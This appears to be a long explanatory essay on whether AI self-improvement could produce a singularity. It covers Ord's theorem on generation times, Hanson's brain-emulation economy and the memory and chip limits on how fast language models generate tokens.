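The argument requires far less than a doubling of speed in each generation. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) looked for the minimum. He assumed that computers produce knowledge and that knowledge improves computers. If computing power is proportional to knowledge, both grow exponentially. If it is proportional to the square of knowledge, perhaps because knowledge increases both the power of each computer and the number of computers, both reach infinity at a finite date.

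The boundary lies surprisingly close to the exponential case. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, tried growth equations that were barely faster than proportional:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1+\ln x) \qquad\qquad \frac{dx}{dt} = x(1+\ln x)^2$$

The equation on the left gives a double exponential, in which the exponent grows exponentially, but $x$ stays finite at every date. Squaring the logarithm, as on the right, makes $x$ infinite at $t = 1$.

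It is easier to see what this means in terms of generations of machines. Suppose the first generation takes two years to design its successor, and the $n$th generation works $n^2$ times as fast as the first. Then the total time is

$$2\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{9} + \tfrac{1}{16} + \dots\right) \approx 3.3 \text{ years}$$

and infinitely many generations fit into it. If the $n$th generation is only $n$ times as fast as the first, the terms are $1, \tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{1}{3}, \tfrac{1}{4}$ and so on, and their sum has no limit. The thousandth generation finishes after 15 years and the millionth after about 29. Machine speed in this case grows exponentially, doubling every 1.4 years.

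By the hundredth generation, each generation is about 2% faster than the last in the singular case and 1% faster in the exponential one. Nobody could forecast chip or software design precisely enough to tell these cases apart, so a model of this kind is poor evidence about whether a singularity will happen, even if its general picture of research is right.

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who popularised the idea of a coming singularity, doubted that the singular equations apply. Sandberg reports that Kurzweil found it hard to justify knowledge growing faster than in proportion to itself, except by a logarithmic factor, and thought infinite knowledge so unlikely that he tentatively preferred a double exponential. His double exponential assumes that computing resources grow at a steady rate regardless of knowledge, which leaves out a feedback that the rest of the argument depends on. Sandberg notes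 that if knowledge helped those resources grow at all, the model would produce a singularity.

### Faster minds and smarter minds

Good's argument was about machines that design more intelligent machines, while the series of halving intervals needs no growth in intelligence. Chalmers distinguishes a speed explosion, in which each generation of machines thinks faster, from an intelligence explosion, in which each generation is more intelligent. He defines the latter more narrowly than most current writers, since speed alone doesn't count. Either could happen without the other. An AI might become a million times faster while remaining no more intelligent than a good engineer, or each generation might be more intelligent than the last but take just as long to design its successor.

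Chalmers also describes a case in which speed and intelligence increase together. Within two subjective years, a machine designs another that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, and each successor does the same. Infinitely many generations pass within four calendar years, so both speed and intelligence exceed every finite level.

The 10% gains in intelligence seem to matter much less here than the speed-up. If machines became 10% more intelligent every two calendar years with no change in speed, their intelligence would take about 15 years to double. With the speed-up, each gain is the same size, but the rate at which the gains arrive grows without limit. After ten generations, the machines are about 2.6 times as intelligent as they were at the start and 1,024 times as fast.

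Chalmers accepts that physics rules out the infinite version. But he argues that human thought is unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits, so machines might still become far faster and more intelligent than people in a short time. That is plausible, but distant limits would only make such gains possible, and each generation of machines might still take a long time to build the next.

### Returns on speed and returns on numbers

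Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gives a reason to think that speed is worth more than the same amount of labour spread over many minds. He describes time as an economic resource, "the ability for events to happen one after another". People in the eleventh century couldn't have reached today's technology by hiring more workers, because someone had to understand electricity before anyone could invent the transistor. Yudkowsky calls the length of such a chain of dependent steps its serial causal depth. A 2013 computer processor could carry out about $10^{14}$ steps in a day, one after another, whereas a single conversation kept up for 150,000 years, with a new remark every five seconds, would contain only about $10^{12}$ remarks.

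Yudkowsky's main evidence is the history of science. There were far more scientists between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, but he sees no sign that the later period brought much more progress. An extra decade seems to help a field more than extra people do. He admits that this is an impression of fields he mostly doesn't work in, and there is no agreed measure of progress to check it against.

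Even if the impression is right, it has several possible explanations. Problems may have become harder at about the rate that fields added scientists. Discoveries may depend so heavily on earlier discoveries that extra scientists have little to do. Or human institutions may waste most of the extra talent, the explanation Yudkowsky favours.

Which of these explanations is right matters much less for fast minds than for many AIs running at human speed. If institutions and experiments sped up along with the scientists, the same discoveries would come sooner, however hard the problems were. Yudkowsky thinks that if either of the first two explanations is right, adding AIs at human speed would help no more than adding humans has. If human institutions are the cause, AIs that cooperate better than humans might gain much more from greater numbers.

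A 1999 chess match shows both the value and the limits of a crowd. Garry Kasparov played a team drawn from more than 50,000 people on the internet, who chose moves by vote, with about 5,000 votes on a typical move. The team played far better than its strongest members could have alone, but Kasparov won after 62 moves. The match is weaker evidence than it sounds because, as Yudkowsky concedes, Kasparov was reading the team's discussions, and the team had no such access to his thinking. A team of AIs could also have copied its best player, which no human team can do.

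Although Yudkowsky values speed so highly, by 2013 he no longer expected faster hardware to drive an intelligence explosion. Chip makers had raised serial speeds very little since 2004, and an AI could improve its algorithms or spread onto existing computers faster than it could get chips from new factories. He still expected very fast thinking to arrive eventually, partly because better algorithms can reach a conclusion in fewer steps. Fast thinkers might then have to wait for their instruments. Yudkowsky is the theorist best known for the two-year series, but he had given up its main premise, that chip speed doubles regularly. He still thought progress depends on how many steps can be carried out one after another.

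### Counting trips round the loop

In the smooth equations used to model AI research, each improvement immediately helps produce the next. In practice, developers first have to test an improvement, build it into a system and put that system to work. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore models how much a better AI adds to research productivity separately from the delay before it does so.

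Ord shows that this delay decides whether a singularity is possible. He treats progress as a series of steps. If $A_n$ is the AI's capability after $n$ trips round the loop, then

$$A_{n+1} = A_n + f(A_n)$$

where $f(A_n)$ is the gain that an AI of capability $A_n$ achieves on its next trip. This equation contains no dates. To add them, Ord writes $T_n$ for the generation time of the $n$th trip, so that the first $n$ trips take

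$$t_n = T_1 + T_2 + \dots + T_n$$

His theorem states that capability reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if, two conditions hold:

- The generation times $T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + \dots$ add up to a finite total.
- The gains add up without bound.

Ord calls the condition on generation times the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's puzzle about completing infinitely many steps in a finite time.

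Each trip around the loop adds a finite amount of capability, so capability is still finite after any finite number of trips. It can therefore reach infinity by some date only if the loop completes infinitely many trips before then, which requires the generation times to have a finite sum. The gains must also not shrink so fast that capability stays below some ceiling. If both conditions hold, capability passes every finite level before the sum of the generation times has elapsed.

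This is why larger gains can't substitute for shorter loops. Starting from a capability of 1, the smooth equation $dA/dt = A^2$ reaches infinity at $t = 1$. If capability instead grows by $A^2$ per trip around the loop, and each trip takes one unit of time, it goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442, but it is still finite after every trip. The smooth version reaches infinity only because each tiny gain feeds back into the process with no delay.

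The opening example passes Ord's test because its generation times of two years, one year, six months and so on have a finite sum. If the AIs could move onto every slight improvement in speed as they made it, without waiting for a full doubling, the same assumptions would give infinite speed after about 2.9 years instead of four.

Ord compares two processes to show how sharp the theorem is. In the first, the trips take $1, \tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{1}{3}, \tfrac{1}{4}, \ldots$ years, and each multiplies capability by $2^A$. There is no singularity because these times have no finite sum. In the second, the $n$th trip takes $1/n^{1.01}$ years and adds only $1/n$ to capability. This process has a singularity because the trips take about 100.6 years in total, and the gains add up without limit.

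The theorem describes what happens in the limit, but the process it classes as singular can be much slower than the one with no singularity over any period of practical interest. Starting from a capability of 1, the process with no singularity takes just over two years to reach a number with 620 digits. The singular process gains only about 69 in 50 years, although it completes the loop more than $10^{29}$ times.

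### Why doubling time hides the difference

Forecasters usually describe accelerating progress as a fall in the doubling time. Suppose every trip round the loop takes 26 weeks, but successive trips multiply capability by 2, 4, 16 and 256. The average doubling time falls from 26 weeks on the first trip to 13, 6.5 and 3.25 weeks on the next three.

The doubling time keeps halving here, as in the series at the start of the section, but the number of doublings of each length also doubles. In the opening example, there was one doubling of two years, one of one year, one of six months and so on, so the total time was finite. Here there is one doubling of 26 weeks, then two of 13 weeks and four of 6.5 weeks. Each group takes 26 weeks, so the total time grows for as long as the process runs. A falling doubling time therefore means that growth is super-exponential, but it doesn't necessarily mean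 that growth will reach infinity in a finite time.

A later paper, *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), reaches a similar result from the standard research equation, which on its own predicts infinite capability at a finite date when the returns to research effort, $r$, are above 1. The paper adds a fixed delay between an improvement in AI and its effect on research. Any fixed delay, however short, removes the singularity, so capability is finite at every date. Growth is still fast, because capability follows a double exponential in which its logarithm is eventually multiplied by $r$ during each delay. With Chan and colleagues' values, $r$ is about 1.39. The number of doublings achieved so far would then itself double about every 13 months with a six-month delay, and about every two months with a one-month delay.

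Li and colleagues also examine what happens if improvements arrive at random times. Without a delay, a singularity still requires $r$ to exceed 1, but it could occur at a range of dates instead of a single one. If each improvement doubles the quality of the software and the first takes 4.5 months on average, their formula gives an average explosion date 19 months away, with a standard deviation of about 7 months. Waiting doesn't make the forecast more precise relative to the time remaining. When the average remaining time has fallen to two months, the uncertainty is still more than a third of it, even for a forecaster who knows $r$ exactly, which nobody does in reality.

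### A worked example

Suppose the first trip round the loop takes 26 weeks and each later trip is 10% shorter. The second takes 23.4 weeks, the third about 21, and the generation times add up to

$$\frac{26}{1-0.9} = 260 \text{ weeks}$$

If nothing stops the loop from shrinking, infinitely many trips fit into five years. If no trip can take less than a week, perhaps because people need that long to train and check a new system, the loop reaches this floor after 31 trips, which take about 250 weeks. The table shows both cases, assuming each trip raises capability by 20%.

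| Week | Trips, no floor | Capability, no floor | Trips, one-week floor | Capability, one-week floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 2 | 1.4 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 130 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 208 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 251 | 31 | 285 | 31 | 285 |
| 255 | 37 | 850 | 35 | 590 |
| 259 | 52 | 13,000 | 39 | 1,200 |
| 260 | Infinite | Infinite | 40 | 1,500 |
| 312 | – | – | 92 | 19 million |

The two cases are identical for the first 250 weeks, so no measurement made in that time could tell them apart. After that, the case with a floor settles into ordinary exponential growth of about 13,000-fold a year, with capability doubling every 3.8 weeks, compared with every 99 weeks at the start.

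This final rate depends heavily on the length of the floor. If no trip can take less than four weeks, the loop stops shrinking after 221 weeks, and capability then grows about elevenfold a year instead of 13,000-fold. Growth after the loop reaches the floor is exponential only because each trip multiplies capability by the same factor, and if each trip added a fixed amount instead, capability would grow linearly.

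The assumption that trips get shorter by a constant percentage is also questionable. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) points out that a larger gain in one generation doesn't necessarily shorten the next, and that validation may take more resources as systems improve. A more capable AI can write code faster, but its developers may need longer to check whether it is safe to use. If each trip were 5% shorter than the last, rather than 10%, the loop would take about 500 weeks to reach the one-week floor, twice as long.

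### Loops of seconds and loops of decades

Ord thinks a floor on generation time is particularly likely because AI development contains many loops of very different lengths. An AI can rewrite its own scaffold (the software that surrounds a model and lets it use tools) within seconds. It takes months to develop a better method of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. It would take decades to develop a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips.

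Ord expects the shortest loops to run out of improvements quickly if everything else stays the same. An AI that keeps redesigning its own scaffold may find some gains, but the model inside the scaffold hasn't changed, which limits how much a better scaffold can help. For rapid progress to continue, the slower loops must also run. AI might shorten each of them greatly, though each probably has some minimum time.

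In *Build, Don't Play* (2026), several loops ran together as AI research agents developed a program that plays the online game Hearthstone Battlegrounds. The program's strategy updated every few seconds to minutes, experiments produced findings within hours, and results from live games came back within days. In 20 days the agents registered about 10,000 experiments and delivered 23 versions of the program. People sent only 0.6% of the messages. This is impressive evidence that AI can run a research loop quickly, but a new version of a frontier model takes far more computing power to train and has to work on far more than one game.

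So a claim that "AI now improves AI every day" is hard to assess without knowing which part it improves. For Ord's theorem, the relevant generation time is how long an improvement takes to make the next round of AI research more productive. A long training run or safety test can take up most of that time even if every other stage takes minutes. Ord suggests that governments might require the leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the later training in which models practise on problems with checkable answers. That seems useful regardless of one's views on singularities, since the figures would also show how often people can inspect a new system.

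### The phases of an explosion

If the loop has a minimum length and capability has an upper limit, Ord expects progress to go through four phases. At first, human researchers produce exponential growth. As AI takes over more of the research, the loop gets shorter and the growth rate rises, so progress is super-exponential. When the loop can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than before. Eventually capability approaches its limit and progress levels off.

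Weeks 0 to 250 of the worked example are in the super-exponential phase. The fast exponential phase follows, and the example leaves out the ceiling. In Ord's picture, the change from one phase to the next is gradual because the growth rate would rise ever more slowly as the loop approached its minimum length.

The ceiling might be well below the limits of intelligence. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may make poor use of the chip. Training data may also lack information about some skills, especially those people find hard to put into words. An explosion could therefore end with AI systems that are superhuman at some tasks and unremarkable at others.

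### What the theorem leaves open

Ord's argument makes a singularity less likely, but few forecasters expected a real one anyway. As Sandberg observes, an infinity in a growth model usually marks the point where something outside the model takes over. For example, in 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date that has just passed. Li and colleagues recall this forecast at the start of their paper. The curve fitted the earlier centuries well, but population growth had stopped following it by the 1970s.

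Measurements of AI progress can't settle which kind of growth is under way, because both of Ord's conditions concern the whole future of the process. Slow growth now could give way to faster growth later, or the reverse. In his example, a capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the monthly rate kept rising in the same way, capability would grow roughly as $e^{0.05t^2}$, which is super-exponential but finite at every date, even though many people would see a singularity coming from those three months of growth.

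Even a true singularity might be harmless if only the measure of an AI's ability became infinite, and not the ability itself. Suppose we measure an AI by how long it works before making a mistake. This figure goes to infinity as the AI's accuracy on some set of tasks reaches 100%. METR's time horizons behave somewhat like this. An AI with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of software task in the test, but it could still be bad at learning new skills or having original ideas.

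Even so, change could be uncomfortably fast. In the worked example, the one-week floor keeps the gain finite, but it is still 1,500-fold over five years, followed by 13,000-fold in the sixth. Ord also points out that danger doesn't require super-exponential growth. If AI only made research run ten times as fast, capability would follow the human path $A(t)$ as $A(10t)$. The curve would keep its shape, with no explosion in the mathematical sense, but each calendar year would bring a decade of progress.

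## How would the transition look to fast minds and to humans?

If a decade of progress happened in one calendar year, it would seem extraordinarily fast to humans, but AIs that think ten times as fast would experience it over ten subjective years, which is the ordinary rate. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the AI theorist Marcus Hutter (2012) asks whether anyone would notice an intelligence explosion at all. He compares insiders, minds running as software in a simulated world, with outsiders, biological humans watching them.

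### Inside and outside a simulated society

If the insiders' computers double in speed, the minds and everything around them run twice as fast. The insiders notice no change in their own world, because their clocks and conversations have sped up along with their thoughts. If they can see the outside world, it appears to slow to half speed, and the humans in it seem slower but no less intelligent.

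If the minds' speed keeps doubling every two subjective years, as in Yudkowsky's series, it becomes infinite after four calendar years. The fast minds experience a doubling every two years forever, all within those four calendar years, and see the outside world slow towards a complete stop.

Humans could record the insiders and replay the recordings in slow motion, but they would quickly fall behind. At 1,000 times human speed, one day's events take 2.7 years to watch. Hutter expects the recording equipment to fail next, leaving humans with only coarse statistics. He suggests that the insiders' society might eventually look like random noise, since an efficient society would compress its data, and perfectly compressed data looks random. So the insiders might not notice an explosion because everything keeps pace with them, and the outsiders might miss it because they can't follow events.

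The argument about noise is weaker than it seems, because insiders could decode their data and explain it slowly, although Hutter thinks human brains would soon be unable to absorb enough of it. In Overcoming Bias' *Hutter on Singularity*, Robin Hanson replies that foragers found farming societies harder to understand as those societies changed faster, but never reached a sharp boundary where understanding became impossible. Humans could also see a new factory go up without following the insiders' thoughts. And if the insiders kept converting more matter into computers, humans would have to compete with them for land and materials, which would be hard to miss.

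Hutter's uniform speed-up is a limiting case. If minds speed up and their surroundings don't, each mind has longer to think about every observation but gets fewer observations per subjective hour. Its decisions should improve, but there is probably a limit to how much anyone can learn by thinking harder about the same facts. Any fast society that depends on physical factories is partly in this position.

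### Converting between the two clocks

The subjective doubling time, introduced earlier, converts a growth rate from one clock to the other:

$$\text{subjective doubling time} = \text{speed} \times \text{calendar doubling time}$$

The most detailed scenario to apply this to is Hanson's. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, describes an economy run by brain emulations, or ems, which are hypothetical software copies of human brains that can be copied and run at different speeds. He expects a typical em to run at 1,000 times human speed and the economy to double roughly every month. One doubling then lasts

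$$1{,}000 \times \tfrac{1}{12} \text{ year} \approx 83 \text{ subjective years}$$

The table shows how long a doubling would seem to take at other speeds and growth rates.

| Speed of the mind | Output doubles yearly | Output doubles monthly | Output doubles weekly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human speed | 1 year | 1 month | 1 week |
| 100 times | 100 years | 8.3 years | 1.9 years |
| 1,000 times | 1,000 years | 83 years | 19 years |
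| 1,000,000 times | 1,000,000 years | 83,000 years | 19,000 years |

With monthly doubling, humans see output rise about 4,000-fold in a year. A typical em experiences the same twelve doublings over 1,000 years, so it sees growth of about 0.8% per subjective year, compared with 3.1% in our own economy. With weekly doubling, the em sees growth of about 3.7%, slightly faster than ours. The economy seems slower to ems than ours does to us only if their speed relative to humans, multiplied by the economy's doubling time, exceeds about 23 years. With monthly doubling, ems would have to run at more than about 280 times human speed.

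Even this slow growth wouldn't make the typical em richer. Factories can make ems as fast as they make anything else, so Hanson expects their numbers to rise until wages are close to the cost of running them. An em could work for a subjective century, see the economy double, and, like a medieval farmer but unlike most workers today, earn about the same at the end as at the beginning.

Hanson expects the era to last a year or two by the calendar, which is 1,000 to 2,000 subjective years for a typical em. While a human slept for eight hours, a typical em would experience about 11 months. Humans would earn no wages, but the wealth of those who owned shares or land would double about every month, as long as em society stayed stable enough to protect their property. Hanson doesn't guarantee that it would.

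### Why speed and growth might match

A doubling time of 83 subjective years is close to the length of a long career because Hanson chose the speed of ems to make the two match. He explains why in a podcast interview, Future Thinkers' *FTP030*. Jobs change about as fast as the economy doubles, so a worker whose career lasts much longer than one doubling finds that their early training is out of date. Hanson thinks an em could work for a century or more before its mind became too inflexible to learn new methods. Fitting a century into a month requires 1,200 times human speed, which he rounds to about 1,000.

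Ems could run faster than this, but they would then have trouble talking to one another. A human takes about a tenth of a second to react, and an em at 1,000 times human speed takes a ten-thousandth. Light travels 30 kilometres in that time, enough for a round trip between ems 15 kilometres apart, so ems much farther apart than that would notice delays in conversation. Hanson gives the 15-kilometre figure in the book's summary and a looser one of 40 kilometres in the interview. At 5,000 times human speed, the distance shrinks to three kilometres, and an em could not easily talk with much of its city.

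Over a wide range of speeds, the computing cost of running an em is about the same per unit of subjective time. Brains do many slow operations at once, so engineers could run an em twice as fast by giving it about twice as much hardware. In a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson estimates that cost stays roughly proportional to speed up to about a million times human speed. Above that, each further gain costs proportionally more, and at perhaps a billion times human speed, spending more would not increase speed at all.

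An em at 1,000 times human speed therefore costs about as much to run as 1,000 ems at human speed, and does about as much work. In Overcoming Bias, Hanson points out that a million AI researchers running at a million times human speed would cost at least as much as a trillion human-speed ems. He is answering people who imagine such researchers running as soon as ems are cheap, and he argues that the economy would have to grow enormously before anyone could afford them.

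Katja Grace (2015) explains in *Time flies when robots rule the earth* that an em running at half speed needs half the computing power but just as much memory to store its mind. Slowing down therefore saves money only until memory becomes the main cost. Using Grace's figures for the brain, Hanson estimated that this happens at about one ten-billionth of human speed, with a range from a millionth to a hundred-trillionth. At the middle estimate, an em that had been running since the beginning of the universe would have experienced about a year.

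Some ems would run faster or slower than the typical speed. Hanson expects managers to run faster so that each can coordinate more people, and he thinks a single very fast em might write an entire complicated program. Ems that deal with humans would run near human speed. Ems that often talk to each other would settle on a few standard speeds.

Distance seems to limit em speeds less strictly than careers do. A dense city would still hold a vast number of ems within three kilometres, and a fast em could slow down to talk to someone further away. So 1,000 is better read as a rough minimum for workers who want their training to last than as a prediction of how fast ems would run.

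In Hanson's account, the economy's growth rate determines how fast minds run, and he lists the belief that faster minds would greatly increase growth among several "myths". He expects fast growth mainly because factories could make workers as quickly as they make machines. If the economy doubled every year instead of every month, minds would need to run at only 100 times human speed to fit a century-long career into one doubling. They would still experience each doubling as taking about a century. That prediction is therefore less fragile than the prediction of monthly doubling, provided the argument about careers is right.

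### Slow roads and slow factories

An em's office would be software, so it could speed up along with the em, as in Hutter's simulated world, but physical objects would not speed up. Scott Alexander's review of the book (*Book Review*, Slate Star Codex) gives the example of a hypersonic airliner that crosses the United States in an hour. To an em running at 1,000 times human speed, the flight would feel like about 40 days, and a half-hour drive across town would feel like three weeks.

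Ems could avoid most travel by meeting in virtual reality or sending copies of themselves over a network, but goods would still have to move. If a shipment takes a month, the economy doubles before it arrives, and the buyer could have put the money to better use nearby. Hanson therefore expects ems to make most things locally and to show little interest in space, since the economy would double twelve times during a year-long one-way trip to Mars.

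Machines would be frustrating too, because a human-sized robot arm would seem to an em to take minutes to complete a gesture. Smaller limbs can move back and forth more quickly, and Hanson calculates that an em at 1,000 times human speed would feel at home in a body about a millimetre tall. Such a body might suit delicate assembly work, but someone would still have to operate large machines such as excavators.

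Building factories causes the largest delay. Alexander quotes Hanson's estimate that today's machine shops and factories can produce their own mass in similar machines in about one to three months. The typical em would experience that as 83 to 250 years. Ems could spend lifetimes improving the design of the next factory while the current one was being built, but construction time would still delay economic growth.

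### Where the monthly doubling comes from

Besides the factory estimate, Hanson has a second argument for monthly doubling, based on economic history. In his earlier growth-modes paper, he fits world output since two million BC with a few periods of steady exponential growth. Output doubled about every 224,000 years while people lived by hunting and gathering, about every 900 years under farming, and about every 15 years in the late twentieth century. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 IEEE Spectrum article for a general audience, Hanson wrote that each new era grew between 60 and 250 times as fast as the last. If the pattern held once more, he wrote, the economy would soon double every week to every month.

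That range is shorter than the article's figures imply. Dividing 15 years by 60 gives three months, and dividing it by 250 gives three weeks. The faster forecast matches Hanson's preferred statistical model, in which the industrial economy is still speeding up towards a doubling time of 6.3 years, or growth of nearly 12% a year. The world economy has since slowed, and now takes about 23 years to double. Growth 60 to 250 times faster than that would give a doubling time of roughly one to five months.

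His other model, which adds several exponential trends together, gives possible doubling times of about three weeks, five weeks, one year and four years for the next era. It therefore leaves room for much slower growth than his preferred model. It also predicted the twentieth century better when he fitted both models to data ending in 1900. It predicted that output would grow 35-fold, and the preferred model predicted 22-fold, while the true figure was 37-fold.

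The data are thin as well. The growth rate for hunting and gathering depends mostly on two population estimates, about 10,000 people two million years ago and about four million when farming began. In the forum discussion *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, David Roodman, who models long-run growth, doubts that the data are good enough for sophisticated mathematics to add much to verbal argument. He finds it plausible that growth accelerated in jumps, but knows of no simple theory that would produce them. He also notes that if Hanson's pattern continued, the jump after the next one might come within days and bring a doubling time of seconds. The pattern must therefore break at some point, and we can't tell from history whether that will happen before or after the next jump.

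### Is monthly doubling credible?

The economist Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague, calls monthly doubling the book's "single craziest claim". Writing on Econlib (2016), he gives it odds of one in a million even if ems arrive, and predicts that at least 95% of economists who study growth empirically would agree with him. He argues that growth on this scale has to overcome "an accelerating series of bottlenecks". Zoning rules alone might stop it, as might shortages of land or some natural resource. A separate Econlib post gives his stronger prediction that the world economy will never double even in a year.

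Hanson answers in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that a forager could have used the same argument against farming, and a farmer against industry. Obstacles probably delayed both, but people eventually overcame them. He adds that the first city or nation to overcome the obstacles might quickly dominate the world, which is a strong reason to try.

The reply shows that growth can jump, and it makes odds of one in a million look much too confident, but it doesn't show that growth can jump this far. The Industrial Revolution took a few centuries, so societies had generations to build ports, train engineers and rewrite laws. If the economy doubled every month, the supply of everything it needs would have to double every month too, or people would have to find a substitute within weeks.

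Doubling robot production every month would be very hard. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?*, production now doubles about every three years and can't grow much faster until new factories open. The supply of precision gears currently limits humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, around 30 times present production. With monthly doubling, production would reach that limit in five months. Suppliers could expand in the meantime, but they would have to grow just as fast.

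Energy is a harder limit. The sunlight reaching Earth provides roughly 10,000 times the energy humanity uses, well above the thousandfold figure that Erdil and Besiroglu give. If energy use kept pace with output, monthly doubling would require all of that sunlight within 14 months. Hanson expects em hardware to use much less energy than a human brain does at the same speed, which would help, but output would rise 17-million-fold over a two-year era of 24 doublings. One reader of Overcoming Bias calculated that output doubling every month would need every atom in the Milky Way within 19 years. That rules out a long era of such growth, which Hanson never proposed.

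Caplan's claim that the economy will never double in a year is also hard to defend. Yudkowsky, replying in the comments, asked what bottleneck no technology could double within a year, and suggested molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) as a way round the obvious ones. Nobody has built such machines, but Caplan's claim covers all future technology. A doubling time somewhere between several months and a few years seems easier to defend than either Caplan's or Hanson's position. Hanson's later wording is slightly more cautious. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes him as expecting a transition of roughly a decade, after which the economy might double "every few months or faster".

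### What carries over to today's AI

Hanson expected ems to arrive before ordinary AI, which he thought would take two to four centuries at past rates of progress. Alexander objected in his review that engineers usually build a technology before they understand its biological counterpart. They built car engines without copying muscles, and aeroplanes without flapping wings. Alexander has been right so far. Ten years after his review, language models do a growing share of research and office work, and nobody has emulated a human brain.

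The argument for faster growth doesn't depend on ems. In the *IEEE Spectrum* article, Hanson says any machines able to do most important mental tasks as well as people would be enough. His reasons are the same ones behind his growth model: machines can be made quickly, and computer prices keep falling. Both apply at least as well to language models.

The effects of distance and slow machinery carry over too, since they depend on physics rather than on brains. For an AI that thinks 1,000 times as fast as a person, the wait for a truck or a chemical reaction is 1,000 times as long in subjective time. The conversion formula works for any mind with a definite speed, although the speed of present systems depends on the task.

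Hanson's match between speed and growth doesn't apply to language models. It assumes workers who take decades to train, improve with experience and become inflexible with age. Developers train a language model once, run as many copies as they like, and often replace it within a year. A copy that works for an afternoon has no career to protect, so nobody has a reason to choose its speed to suit the economy's doubling time. An economy run by such systems might double every 2, 83 or 10,000 of their subjective years.

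## How fast do AI systems think, and what limits their speed?

A brain emulation would go through the same steps as a brain, so it would have an exact speed relative to a human. Language models go through different steps, so we can compare their speed with people's only by timing a piece of work. The usual measure is output speed, the number of tokens (word fragments) a model produces each second. A person speaking at 150 words a minute produces about three tokens a second. Leading models produce about 50, and a few services offer several hundred, but models tend to use many more tokens than people would for the same work.

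### One token at a time

A model reads a long prompt quickly because it processes all the tokens at once, but it writes one token at a time. Each new token depends on the ones before it, so the chips have to run the model again for every token. Running more copies of the model produces more answers but doesn't make any single answer finish sooner.

The slowest part of each step is often reading memory. A model contains billions of parameters, the numbers it learned in training, and the processor has to fetch them for every token. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the time per token on a single chip as

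$$\max\left(\frac{pN}{B},\ \frac{2Nb}{C}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $p$ is the number of bytes per parameter, and $B$ is the number of bytes the chip can read per second. $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations the chip can do per second, and $b$ is the number of users it serves at once. The first term is the reading time and the second is the arithmetic time. The chip reads and calculates at the same time, so the longer of the two determines the speed.

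Llama 3 8B is a small model with eight billion parameters of two bytes each. Nvidia's H100 chip reads 3.3 trillion bytes a second, so it takes about 4.8 milliseconds to read all the parameters, which it must do for each token. This limits the model to about 200 tokens a second for each user. The arithmetic for one user's token takes only about 0.016 milliseconds, so the chip could do the arithmetic for about 300 users in the time it takes to read the parameters once. Serving those users together would cut the cost of each token to a 300th.

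Companies therefore serve many users together. *Lifecycle-Optimal Tokenization* (2026) describes the same pattern in the last stage of the calculation, where the cost per token falls in proportion to the number of users until arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. In practice, sharing also slows each user's responses, partly because the chip has to read a separate stored record of every conversation. mlechner, in *The Economics of LLM Inference*, compares the chip to a painter who rotates between eight flats while the paint dries. She finishes all eight in about 14 hours instead of 24, but the first tenant waits three or four times as long as if she had painted only that flat.

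Larger models need several chips, which share the work of reading the model's weights but then have to combine their results. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, and in Erdil's simplest model the chips combine results four times per layer, or 320 times per token. With 26 chips, reading takes 1.6 milliseconds per token and combining takes 2.6, which gives about 234 tokens a second. Adding chips beyond 26 lowers the speed. With 100 chips, reading takes only 0.4 milliseconds but combining takes 5.8, so the speed falls to about 160 tokens a second.

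As a rule of thumb, quadrupling a model's parameters halves its speed, while doubling memory speed makes the model only 26% faster. Developers can reduce the slowdown from size by building models that use only some of their parameters for each token. Erdil estimates that DeepSeek-V3, which works this way, can generate at most 215 tokens a second on H100s. The maximum for Llama 3.1 405B, which has fewer parameters but uses all of them for each token, is 122.

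Another technique, speculative decoding, partly overcomes the one-token limit. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, keeping those before the first one it rejects. If the large model accepts each token with 80% probability and the small model drafts four at a time, each pass yields about three tokens. Erdil finds that speculative decoding roughly doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B at about the same cost per token, with no loss of quality.

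### Speeds since 2023

A few years ago, 10 tokens a second was good enough because it matched human reading speed, according to Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models*, a summary of Erdil's paper. The most capable models now run several times faster, but their standard speeds changed little during 2026. In March, AI Driven Office's *AI Model Comparison* (2026) listed Claude Opus 4.6 at 41 tokens a second and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 103. The later Claude Opus 5 produces about 53, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

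Two of the leading models released in September have speeds in the same range. *Claude Fable 5.1*, by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, gives speeds of 55 to 69 tokens a second for that model, depending on how much effort the user asks for. The firm's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 45 to 49 for OpenAI's model.

Speed at a fixed level of quality has risen much more. *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a 2024 essay in *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, points out that Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash was about ten times as fast as the original GPT-4, released a year earlier, and did about as well on reasoning tests. Developers of the most capable models have mostly used such gains to improve quality.

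Customers can also pay for speed. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a standard price of \$40 per million output tokens, and \$80 for a fast mode that runs the same model up to 2.5 times as fast. Anthropic recommends the fast mode for live debugging and tight deadlines, and the standard mode for long tasks that the model does on its own.

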